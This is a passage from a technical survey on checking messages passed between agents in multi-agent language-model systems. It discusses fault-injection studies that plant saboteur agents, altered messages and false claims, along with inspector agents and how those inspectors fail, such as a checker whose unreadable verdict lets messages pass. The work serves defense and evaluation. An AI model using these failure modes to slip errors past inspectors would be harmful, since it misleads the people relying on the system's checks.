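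Handoffs can also weaken instructions and hide doubts. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handoffs that turn an order to stop into a caveat, or one agent's duty to get approval into an optional check for the next. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a single required field can hide a sender's uncertainty. A sender unsure whether the figure is 60 or 68 must enter one number under "costs", and the next agent treats it as certain.

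### Carrying the status past the model

In another experiment, structured messages held up much better. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that a fact-checking dataset lists as neither supported nor refuted and passed them through chains of five small models. Each model had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything. The models passed on either plain text or a record with separate fields for the claim, its status, source, evidence and history.

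When the same model filled all five places in the chain, 63% of the plain-text claims and 97% of the structured ones kept their original meaning to the end. With five different models, the figures were 31% and 96%. Some of this gain may come from copying, since the structured prompt gives the model a claim to return in a field. In the mixed chain, the first three models returned the structured claims with no measurable change in meaning. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately, so their results don't show whether knowing a claim's provenance made the models more careful.

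Provenance survived less well than the claims. In the same-model chains, 84–94% of outputs at each stage kept all the provenance that stage had received. Only 65% did at one stage of the mixed chain, where Mistral 7B did the rewriting. If losses at the five stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would keep complete provenance through a same-model chain. Losses probably cluster in certain models, which would make the true figure higher.

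Software can avoid these losses by copying the status, source and evidence from one message to the next, so that the model rewrites only the text. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to its claim, but did not build such a system. The receiver also has to act on the status. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) adds an instruction to treat each claim as a hypothesis, but Gong and colleagues found that labels on a draft barely changed how often receivers adopted its errors. Code that withholds an unverified claim, or blocks an action based on it, doesn't depend on the label changing the model's behavior.

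That code still has to match each status to the right part of the rewritten text. If a model merges a verified cost figure and an unverified explanation into one sentence, neither status applies to the whole sentence. The code then has to split the sentence or mark all of it as unverified.

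## Separate inspectors and second routes to the evidence

If a message arrives without evidence that the receiver can check, the receiver can challenge the message, a separate agent can inspect it in transit, or the receiver can get the same evidence by another path.

Suppose a worker agent reads costs of 60 million dollars in the accounts, but its message gives 68 million. A receiver that is only instructed to be suspicious of the message has no new information about the costs. An inspector may also have the original request and the other agents' messages, so it could find that an earlier message gave 60 million. A receiver that opens the accounts can see the correct figure even if every message gives 68 million.

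### What the inspector gets to see

A separate reviewer can do better than an agent that checks its own work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the best design with a low-cost separate critic raised accuracy by 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points on two benchmarks. The best self-checking design gained 6.0 and 6.2 points and cost more.

A critic that saw only the task's requirements and the agent's changes produced a larger gain (21.2 points) than one that read the agent's whole working record (13.2 points). The difference was smaller when the critics also had to inspect the visual output, with gains of 23.8 and 21.6 points. Reading the agent's account of its own work may lead the critic to repeat the agent's reading of the task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) guards against this by hiding the candidate's account from the role that writes down what the task requires. It also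 notes that a working record may leave out the final state of the files, so a critic that reads only the record can't check them.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them.

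### The Challenger and the Inspector

In an early controlled study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a suspicious receiver with a separate inspector. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, using two methods. AutoTransform has a model rewrite the agent's instructions so that the agent keeps its role but makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each.

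The tasks were writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating Chinese sentences, and judging which of two texts was better. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the tasks, both kinds of fault, and two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

| Structure | How messages travel | Systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
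| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent hears from several others | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In MAD, two debaters argue before a judge, and only one debater is faulty, so the judge also receives arguments from a sound one. On programming tasks with altered messages, MAD lost only 8.5 points. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2, the same as the linear MetaGPT. A hierarchy is also vulnerable to faults in its higher-level agents. On the arithmetic questions, a faulty solver cut AgentVerse's score from 28 to 20, and making the planner faulty as well cut it to 12.

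The researchers then added two defenses to the weaker structures. The Challenger is an extra instruction warning every agent that a "vicious agent" is taking part. It asks each agent to label the incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads the conversation so far and the latest message, and rewrites the message if it finds deliberate errors. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved.

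| Defense | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that the defenses recovered "up to 96.4%" of the errors. This figure comes from the AutoTransform column and measures lost performance, not errors:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%.

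That result is the best case. With AutoInject, the two defenses together recovered 93.2% of the loss, and the Inspector alone recovered 76%. These runs used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Hierarchical systems also had an advantage with Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini, but those models are old too.

The Challenger's success is surprising, since Gong and colleagues found that general warnings helped receivers only a little. The warning here was much stronger, because it told the agents that a saboteur was present. The mistakes were also planted, and a model can often find a bug by reading the code.

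Self-collaboration also had an external compiler. When AutoInject planted syntax errors, the system still solved 75.6% of the problems, but it solved only 40.9% when AutoInject planted semantic errors, which a compiler accepts. The compiler gave the system information that didn't depend on the sender's wording. Reading alone isn't always enough. In one example, an agent found a bug in a function, but then approved the same faulty line after a comment beside it said the bug had been fixed. The same comment could mislead an inspector that reads it, but it wouldn't affect the result of a test run.

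### Faults between the sender and the receiver

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied messages that were sound when sent but corrupted on the way. They did over 29,000 runs of 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B.

Their software interfered with messages after the sender wrote them and before the receiver read them. It targeted requests to worker agents, observations returned by tools, and finished evidence passed to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived too late, out of date, altered or incomplete.

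Zhou and colleagues compared three workflows. In Sequential, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent. In Hierarchical, a supervisor delegates to a worker, which sends its evidence back to the supervisor. Flat is the sequential chain plus a link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.

Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The researchers call a failure silent if the run carried on without an immediate rejection or stop. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and the share depended heavily on the fault:

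| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence never delivered, or too late | 0% |

An incomplete message is harder to notice than a lost one, which usually stops something. In one Reddit run, the evidence reached the verifier without three required fields, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was still right, but the run counted as a failure because the scoring also required the answer to rest on the expected evidence. Some of the failures in this study are therefore unsupported answers rather than wrong ones.

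### Why the extra link helped

Flat succeeded in 53.0% of the faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The gap is so large partly because five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment struck the evidence handoff, and Flat's extra link copied the evidence before the fault could reach it. Flat's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other workflows when the evidence handoff was lost, and about 42 points higher when its content was altered. For faults at the two earlier locations, the difference was below 0.7 points, because the extra link then carried whatever the damaged request or observation had produced. If most of the faults had been placed earlier, the three workflows would have had similar success rates.

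Reading the source again could replace the extra link. On website administration tasks, the worker reads tables in a loop, so it may see the information again after an observation goes missing. In 82 of 110 DeepSeek runs in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, the worker received another table after the loss, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the evidence handoff was lost instead, the worker had already finished reading, and none of the 110 runs succeeded.

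Even a stronger model can't recover a fact that never reaches it. On 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2–4.5% of the failed runs, while changing the workflow to Flat rescued 19.3–27.0%.

The extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in Sequential and 16.6% in Flat. On the software repair tasks, Flat failed in every run where part of the evidence was missing, even though the extra link carried a complete copy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm from missing content to the tasks' evidence requirements. A complete copy elsewhere in the system is evidently not enough if an agent accepts the incomplete one.

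### Fetching the evidence again

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections in a further 1,098 runs. One resends missing messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches that evidence again. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending rescued 72 and evidence checking rescued only the other 34.

On a set of Reddit tasks, evidence checking raised success to 77.8%, the same rate as without faults, from 44.4% when content was missing and 33.3% when it was altered. It also caught errors that did not show in the final score. In one test of Flat, every unprotected run succeeded, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them.

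The most informative test let the corruption spread further each time. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18 when both protections were used.

| What the corruption reached | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| That handoff and the evidence fetched again | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path to the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

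Recovery worked only while an unaffected path to the evidence remained. Forwarding another copy of the corrupted message doesn't create such a path. If the corrupted message contains the figure 68, the receiver has to check the accounts or ask an agent that got its figure from them by an unaffected path.

Fetching evidence only after a failed check, rather than every time, saved two web requests (13–15%) per fault-free run. Success in those runs stayed the same.

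### Why the two studies rank the structures differently

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical systems lost the least performance, while Zhou and colleagues found theirs as fragile as a plain chain. The two studies use the same names for different designs. The judge in MAD receives input from two debaters working on the same problem, while the supervisor in the later study receives input from a single worker. The later study's Flat workflow is a chain with a bypass, whereas Camel is a discussion among equals.

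The two studies also tested different faults. Zhou and colleagues damaged messages after a worker had produced its evidence, so a second copy from that worker was undamaged. Huang and colleagues made the worker unreliable or altered everything it sent, so a bypass would have delivered the same errors twice. If the worker misreads 60 as 68, it sends 68 down both links. To catch the error, another agent has to read the accounts itself, much as MAD's second debater solves the problem from scratch.

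The tasks probably widened the gap. An agent can often correct a bad translation or a faulty short program from its own knowledge, but it can't guess the contents of a particular web page or code repository. The scoring in the later study also required evidence, which made a damaged handoff harder to recover from.

Other comparisons are better evidence for feedback and cross-checking than for any particular structure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes MAS-FIRE, an experiment with synthetic faults in which systems with feedback loops neutralized over 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) attributes error correction to a coordinating agent that cross-checks the others' results before combining them, and found no correction when agents worked without any such exchange.

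### When two routes share a source

Adding agents doesn't add a second route to the evidence if they all read the same corrupted text. Yu and colleagues planted false information in six workflows that answered HotpotQA questions with three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by 16–27 points on average, depending on the model, when the false information was in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent received it.

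They also tested where new evidence helps most, using inputs without planted errors. Their method selects one agent that seems to need help and gives retrieved passages only to that agent. This used 55–60% of the tokens needed to give passages to every agent. Compared with that approach, accuracy was 2 points lower on Qwen3.5-9B, more than 2 points lower on the older Qwen2.5-14B, and 4 points higher on the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

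A second agent can also redo the analysis from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's answer. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check the reference answers for finance and law tasks that its system writes. The second agent receives the goal, the quoted passages and a description of each figure it must produce, but not the figures themselves. A third agent compares the two analyses. The comparison exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates.

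The third agent also reopens the evidence and checks the assumptions that both analyses may share, in case the passages omit something, such as a correction to the accounts. Later reviewers still sent back many of the tasks, most often because the question did not match its scoring rules.

*PaperAnchor* (2026) compares inspection with checks against the data, using a random sample of 300 numbers that writing agents had added or changed in response to reviewers. Two models agreed that 13 of the numbers were errors. Recomputing the numbers from the data caught 12 of these errors, and an inspector built on Claude Opus caught 11. Looking the numbers up among stored results caught only one, because the agents had calculated new figures.

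However, recomputation flagged at least 18 of the 193 numbers that the two models considered correct, while the Opus inspector, at a fixed cutoff, flagged none. Measured against human labels, the inspector caught 9 of 16 errors and raised three false alarms. Recomputation and inspection also missed different errors, so a system with the resources to run both has a reason to do so.

### An inspector that remembers earlier claims

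The Inspector tested by Huang and colleagues read the conversation afresh for each message. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, propose one that keeps a record of every claim, where it came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts. Their software sits between the agents and leaves the workflow unchanged. It handles each message as follows:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
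2. A small model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and anything else is yellow.
3. Green claims pass. If there are red claims, the software sends the message back with the conflicting evidence and asks the sender to rewrite it.
4. The treatment of yellow claims depends on the setting. Speed passes them on with a tag that marks them as uncertain. Balanced checks those from influential agents, such as summarizers. Strict checks them all, using a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini.
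5. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the software drops any claims that are still red and sends the rest on.

The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They compared their software with self-reflection, in which the sender reviews its own message, and with two existing guards. AGrail checks whole messages, and the other, a control-flow guard, checks whether each step follows a permitted route. A result counts as "safe" in the table if it is both usable and free of the planted claim.

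| Defense | Free of the planted claim | Safe | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard score fairly well in the first column, but they rarely left a usable result. A guard can keep a false claim out of the final report by stopping the report from being produced at all. Returning only the disputed claims let the work continue.

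According to the paper's abstract, its software prevents infection in "at least 89% of runs", but this figure is an average for the Speed setting. On that setting, the software kept out one style of planted claim in only 58.3% of LangGraph runs. Another style got through in 23.3% of LangGraph runs under all three settings.

Xie and colleagues also tested the Strict version with parts removed. When messages were not split into claims, 40.0% of final results were free of the planted claim, and without screening, 14.4% were. When the software screened claims but could not block them or send them back, the figure was 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no defense. That version also used the most tokens in the comparison, about 35,000. An inspector therefore needs the power to stop a message. It also needs a rule for what happens when its own check fails. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats an unreadable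 verdict from its checking model as no flag, so a message passes whenever that checker fails.

Strict and Balanced use a knowledge base that the researchers built as a reference, an advantage many receivers lack. Speed doesn't use it and still did nearly as well, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the process. But that process favors whatever the system confirms first. If the confirmed record contained a false cost of 68, the software would send back a later, correct 60.

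## Accepting, rejecting or checking further, and what each costs

When a message looks doubtful, the receiver still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a report of 68 million dollars in costs fails a check. The receiver has at least six options:

| Option | What the receiver does | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Takes 68 as the figure | The damage a false figure does |
| Discount | Gives 68 less weight than other evidence | Some harm from a false figure, or less benefit from a true one |
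| Ask again | Asks the sender where 68 came from | A delay, and perhaps the same mistake again |
| Verify | Opens the accounts | Time and money |
| Set aside | Works without 68 but keeps it in case other evidence supports it | A gap in the work |
| Reject | Discards the whole message | A true figure, and anything else useful in the message |

Discounting works best when ordinary code combines the reports, because in the override experiments warnings and labels barely changed how often receivers adopted wrong drafts. Asking again takes time. In UnCoBench, GPT-5.6 Sol needed more than twice as many rounds when a colleague failed to reply.

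### When removing a message pays

Let G be the average gain in accuracy from removing a wrong message, and L the average loss from removing a right one. If a share P of the flagged messages are wrong (the detector precision), removing a flagged message changes accuracy on average by

PG − (1 − P)L.

This is positive only if P is greater than L/(G + L), the break-even precision.

Gong and colleagues provide the figures for gpt-4o-mini as the receiver. On BIRD, removing the 92 wrong messages raised accuracy by 10.9 points, or ten correct answers. Removing all 150 messages lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, or two correct answers net. Removing the 58 right messages must therefore have lost twelve correct answers, which makes L 20.7 points and the break-even precision 66%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

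The researchers also tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message alongside the receiver's evidence and flagged those it classified as wrong. The receiver then answered the flagged items without the message.

| Benchmark | Messages that were wrong | G | L | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61.3% | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 91.8% | +6.0 |
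| MuSiQue | 43.8% | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | 81.1% | +1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13.3% | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35.0% | −1.2 |

Accuracy rose where the detector exceeded the break-even and fell where it didn't. The changes are small, though, and each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 or 8 points. The 94% is also uncertain, because G for 2WikiMultihopQA comes from only 16 wrong messages. In another run, removing the same 16 messages lowered the score by 1.4 points. If wrong messages do no harm on average, removing them can't improve accuracy, however precise the detector is.

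The break-even also depends on what happens after the message is removed. When a different model answered the flagged items without the message, accuracy rose by 9.3 points on BIRD, 7.5 on MuSiQue and 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The published averages imply break-evens of only about 37%, 18% and 33% for this approach. A detector too imprecise to justify just deleting messages may therefore still be good enough to decide when a different model should answer.

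Most, but not all, of the extra benefit came from using more capable models. Although gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4o-mini are about equally accurate alone, gpt-4.1-mini recovered 17.4 points on the wrong BIRD messages, while gpt-4o-mini without the message recovered 10.9.

Rejecting every message has a precision equal to the base rate, so it improves accuracy if the base rate is above the break-even. On BIRD, the base rate of 61% was just below the break-even of 66%, so removing every message slightly lowered accuracy. On HotpotQA, the accuracies reported earlier give a G of 20.4 and an L of 5.2, which put the break-even at 20%. Half the messages there were wrong, so gpt-4o-mini would have been more accurate if it had ignored them all.

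G and L also differ between receivers. GLM-5, one of the three stronger receivers that messages hurt overall, scored 12.7 points higher on BIRD without messages. A team would therefore need to measure both again for each pair of sender and receiver.

### How the base rate changes the requirement

Gemini's precision fell from 92% on BIRD to 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA, mostly because wrong messages were rarer there. It caught 61% of the wrong messages and flagged 9% of the right ones on BIRD, compared with 44% and 12.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With BIRD's rates, its precision on 2WikiMultihopQA would still have been only 52%.

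With b again for the base rate, and d and f for the shares of wrong and right messages that the detector flags, removal breaks even when

f = d × b/(1 − b) × G/L.

GPT-4o caught 72% of the messages with altered numbers in the financial pipeline. With BIRD's figures, a detector that catches 72% of wrong messages could flag up to 0.72 × 1.59 × 0.53, or about 60%, of the right ones before removing flagged messages did more harm than good. With 2WikiMultihopQA's figures, the limit is 0.72 × 0.154 × 0.067, or about 0.7%.

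To justify deleting a message, a flag needs a likelihood ratio (d/f) of only 1.2 on BIRD but about 97 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A-Trust, the attention-based detector, reached about 12 in the tests described earlier, and the finance consistency test reached about 5. Either ratio would be high enough on BIRD but not on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The limit gets tighter if the detector makes the same mistakes as the sender. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model this by multiplying the share of errors caught by 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how much the detector's failures depend on the sender's. They assumed this relationship rather than measuring it. With ρ at 0.4, the 72% falls to 43%, and the two limits fall to about 36% and 0.4%.

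Low base rates cause the same problem for models that check citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) concludes that such checks are worthwhile only where false citations are common or where people review the flags before acting on them.

### How false rejects build up

A false-alarm rate that seems low at one handoff can affect many chains. If each handoff wrongly rejects 5% of sound messages, and these mistakes are independent, a chain of ten sound messages passes untouched with probability

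0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

Four in ten chains with no corrupted messages therefore lose at least one message to a false rejection. If the false rejection rate is 1% per handoff, 90% of these chains lose none. For 95% to lose none, the rate must be about 0.5%.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, as they did in the tests of Maat, the contract checker. More chains then finish without a false alarm than the formula predicts, but false alarms keep stopping the same kinds of work.

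A false reject doesn't always ruin the result, since the receiver may find the answer another way. With BIRD's L of 20.7 points, a 5% false-reject rate would lower accuracy by about 1 point per handoff.

Fewer handoffs would also mean fewer false rejects, but each agent would then have to work through a longer context, which tends to make it less accurate. Anchan and Sen separately measured the loss at each handoff and the decline over a long context on a ledger-reconciliation task. From these measurements, they predicted that a team of agents working five steps each would beat a single agent on tasks longer than about ten steps. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 points of the prediction each time. They didn't test any task short enough to show the single agent winning.

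### Keeping the useful parts of a wrong message

Rejecting a wrong message also discards any correct formula or fact in it. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, measured how much such messages help. Five agents each solved a problem and wrote down their answer and reasoning, and then another agent, the integrator, read all five messages and gave the final answer. The value of a message is

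chance of a correct final answer with all five messages − chance with that message removed.

In one problem about rolling metal, all five messages gave wrong answers. One message contained a formula that gives the right answer, 7.00 mm, but stated its answer as 1.73 mm. The integrator answered correctly in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages and in none of 20 runs without that one. Removing a different message instead led to correct answers in 19 of 20 runs. An answer checker would have rejected both messages, although the integrator needed the first to answer correctly and the second caused most of its errors.

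Yang and colleagues retested 73 messages with wrong answers that had seemed to help the model Gemma-4-31B, running each 20 more times. Thirty-four passed a statistical test for helping again, while false positives alone should have produced at most 11 to 21. In a separate test, messages that had seemed helpful raised accuracy by 20 points more than neutral text of the same length in words, so the benefit didn't come only from a longer prompt.

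The effect is uneven, however. On one math benchmark, only 8 of 42 candidates passed, compared with 26 of 31 elsewhere. Excluding another benchmark, SciBench, the number that passed would no longer exceed the strictest estimate of false positives. The evidence was also weaker for the other model, gpt-oss-120b.

They then compared two ways of choosing which message to remove, if any. A rule that used each message's measured effect was 1.6 points more accurate than the best rule based only on which answers were correct. About 89% of this advantage came from problems where all five answers were wrong. When at least one answer was right, the two rules almost always did equally well.

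Neither rule is usable in a working system, because both need known answers and many repeated runs. Yang and colleagues found no practical way to recognize useful errors in advance.

A receiver that finds an error can discard only the affected parts of a message. Suppose a message reports revenue of 80, costs of 68 and a profit of 12, but the accounts show costs of 60. The receiver can keep the revenue and correct the costs, but it must also recompute the profit as 20, because the sender calculated it from the wrong costs.

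Gong and colleagues tried a cruder version of the same idea, passing on a wrong draft's reasoning without its final answer, but keeping the draft and pointing out the specific error helped more.

### What a check is worth

A check is useful only if its result could change what the receiver does. Its expected value is the expected cost of the receiver's best decision without the check, minus the expected cost if the receiver makes the best decision for each possible result, minus the cost of the check itself.

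In an invented example, a message has a 10% chance of being wrong. Setting it aside costs 20, and a check costs 4 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The check passes 82% of messages, about 1.2% of which are wrong, and flags 18%, half of which are wrong. The best choice then depends on the damage a wrong message would do:

| Damage if the receiver acts on a wrong message | Expected cost of using it | Expected cost of checking, then deciding | Cost of setting it aside | Best choice |
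|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 7 | 20 | Use |
| 100 | 10 | 8.6 | 20 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17.6 | 20 | Check |
| 2,000 | 200 | 24 | 20 | Set aside |

In the first row, the receiver would use even a flagged message, because a 50% chance of losing 30 is an expected loss of 15, less than the 20 lost by rejecting it. In the last row, it would reject even a message that passed, because a 1.2% chance of losing 2,000 is an expected loss of about 24. The check can't change the decision in either case, so its fee is wasted. Checking is the best choice when the damage is between about 84 and 1,240.

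Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that as the stakes rise, the best choice shifts from using a memory to checking it first, and then to rejecting it unchecked. If the check costs too much, checking is never the best choice. If the check never errs and its cost is low enough, it remains worthwhile however high the stakes.

They study an agent's own stored memories, which resemble messages from an earlier session. In their main example, an agent has a customer's address that it stored sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent cannot decide when to check from a score based on the memory alone.

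The researchers built a program, AMV-Guard, that estimates these values before each action. On simulated tool-use tasks, checking everything cost an average of 1.976 in the benchmark's units, and AMV-Guard's checks cost 1.219. Task success was almost the same, at 74.6% and 73.9%, while the overall rate of harm fell from 28.0% to 7.0%.

AMV-Guard achieved that partly by declining more actions. It allowed 44%, compared with 63% when the system checked everything. A fairer comparison is with a fixed policy that has the same information, and AMV-Guard's checks used 34% fewer resources than that policy's.

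Valuing checks one at a time can also underestimate them, because two results together may change a decision that neither would change alone. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worth running.

### Whether models choose the right checks

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models make these choices well. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row on whether to rely on an imperfect partner, test it, help it or do the work another way. The instructions gave every probability and cost, so the researchers could work out the best action at each point by going through every possible outcome.

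GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model could test one of two partners before starting work. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these. In the remaining 32, the six models other than GPT-5.6 Sol bought 108 needless tests between them. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In 61 of the 108 cases, even a free test would have been worthless, because no result could have led to a better decision.

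Some of the other needless tests gave useful information but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046. Models also skipped tests that were worth their fee. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 5, so simply telling models to test less would not solve the problem.

Receivers can also learn about a sender by using its work in a way that shows whether the sender was right. In one scenario, two advisers suggest different routes. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first, but shows only that at least one route worked. Relying on a single adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68.

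Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off. But when seven of the same scenarios offered the information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time.

Better probability estimates alone don't fix these decisions. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. A designer who can estimate the costs could have ordinary code calculate the value of a check and leave the model to interpret the message. The code would usually have to use rough estimates, because real systems rarely provide exact probabilities and costs.

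### What checks cost and where to put them

Checking a message can cost much more than producing it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared five common methods, including self-revision, majority voting over several sampled answers, and debate before a judge. A single check took up to 28.9 times as long as running the step without one, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Consensus among several agents can also be expensive. Self-Anchored Consensus, for example, used 91 calls per question.

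Using more compute for a check didn't always improve the answers. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 74.5% without a check. It fell to 68.0% when a model wrote a new answer from several samples, but rose to 76.0% when the same model picked one of the samples. On tasks that required tools, one version of the rewriting method cut accuracy from 65.8% to 39.7%, probably because the judging model didn't follow the required format.

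More recently, *HALLMARK* reported that checking a citation with a single model call costs about a hundred times as much as using a rule-based program. Checkers that work as agents cost two to five times as much as the single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

To decide which steps to check, Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows. They changed an agent's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then measured how much the final result worsened. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Among the middle steps, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference. Their system, Sherlock, allocates its checking budget in that order.

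Early checks worked best in the financial pipeline, where every error started in the first agent's output. By contrast, Ro and colleagues planted faults at every position. Later agents could often correct a fault in the middle, but no agent came after the last step to correct a fault there. A team that knows where its errors usually start should give that more weight than a general ranking.

Sherlock also saves time by letting the next agents start work while a check runs. If the check changes the message substantially, the system discards their work and starts again from the corrected version. With m as the chance that the check leaves the message unchanged, the expected waste is

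(1 − m) × the cost of the work done in the meantime.

For most of the methods, m was above 0.6. Running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. Sherlock was 18.3% more accurate than the same workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a competing system that searches for good workflows by trial and error. The tests used small models that are now old, so the time and cost multiples will have changed.

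Acting on a message before the check finishes is safe only when the system can undo the resulting work. An agent can discard a draft report, but it should wait for the check before issuing a refund, which it can't take back.

### Repeating a check

Repeating an imperfect check catches more errors but also rejects more sound messages. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give an exact formula for a system that accepts a message only if it passes t checks, and otherwise asks for a new one. Let ε be the chance that a message is wrong, pₐ the chance that a check passes a wrong message and pᵣ the chance that it rejects a right one. The share of accepted messages that are wrong is then

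εpₐᵗ / [εpₐᵗ + (1 − ε)(1 − pᵣ)ᵗ].

The next table applies this to a case where 10% of messages are wrong and a check catches 72% of wrong messages but also rejects 5% of right ones. A check costs 0.874 times as much as a message, the ratio Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra.

| Checks a message must pass | Accepted messages that are wrong | Right messages rejected | Cost per accepted message |
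|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 4.7 |

The formula assumes that the checks err independently and that each new message is a fresh attempt. If all three checks always gave the same verdict, 3.2% of accepted messages would still be wrong, and each accepted message would cost 4.1. Real checks fall between full independence and full agreement, though the gates in the financial pipeline mostly missed the same figures. A sender that repeats its mistakes will keep sending the same wrong message until the checks accept it.

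Zhao and colleagues also worked out how often to check a long chain. Suppose a system checks after every k steps and redoes all k if it finds an error. Frequent checks cost more, but rare ones waste more work when something goes wrong. With a perfect check that costs c times as much as a step, and a small error rate ε per step, the cheapest interval is roughly

k ≈ √(c/ε).

In a test on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, GPT-6 Astra made an error on about 4.9% of steps, so without checks 51 of 100 chains were correct. The rough formula gives an interval of 4.2 steps between checks, and the exact version gives 3.8. Checking every four steps was the cheapest policy that met the reliability target, and it failed on one of 100 new chains.

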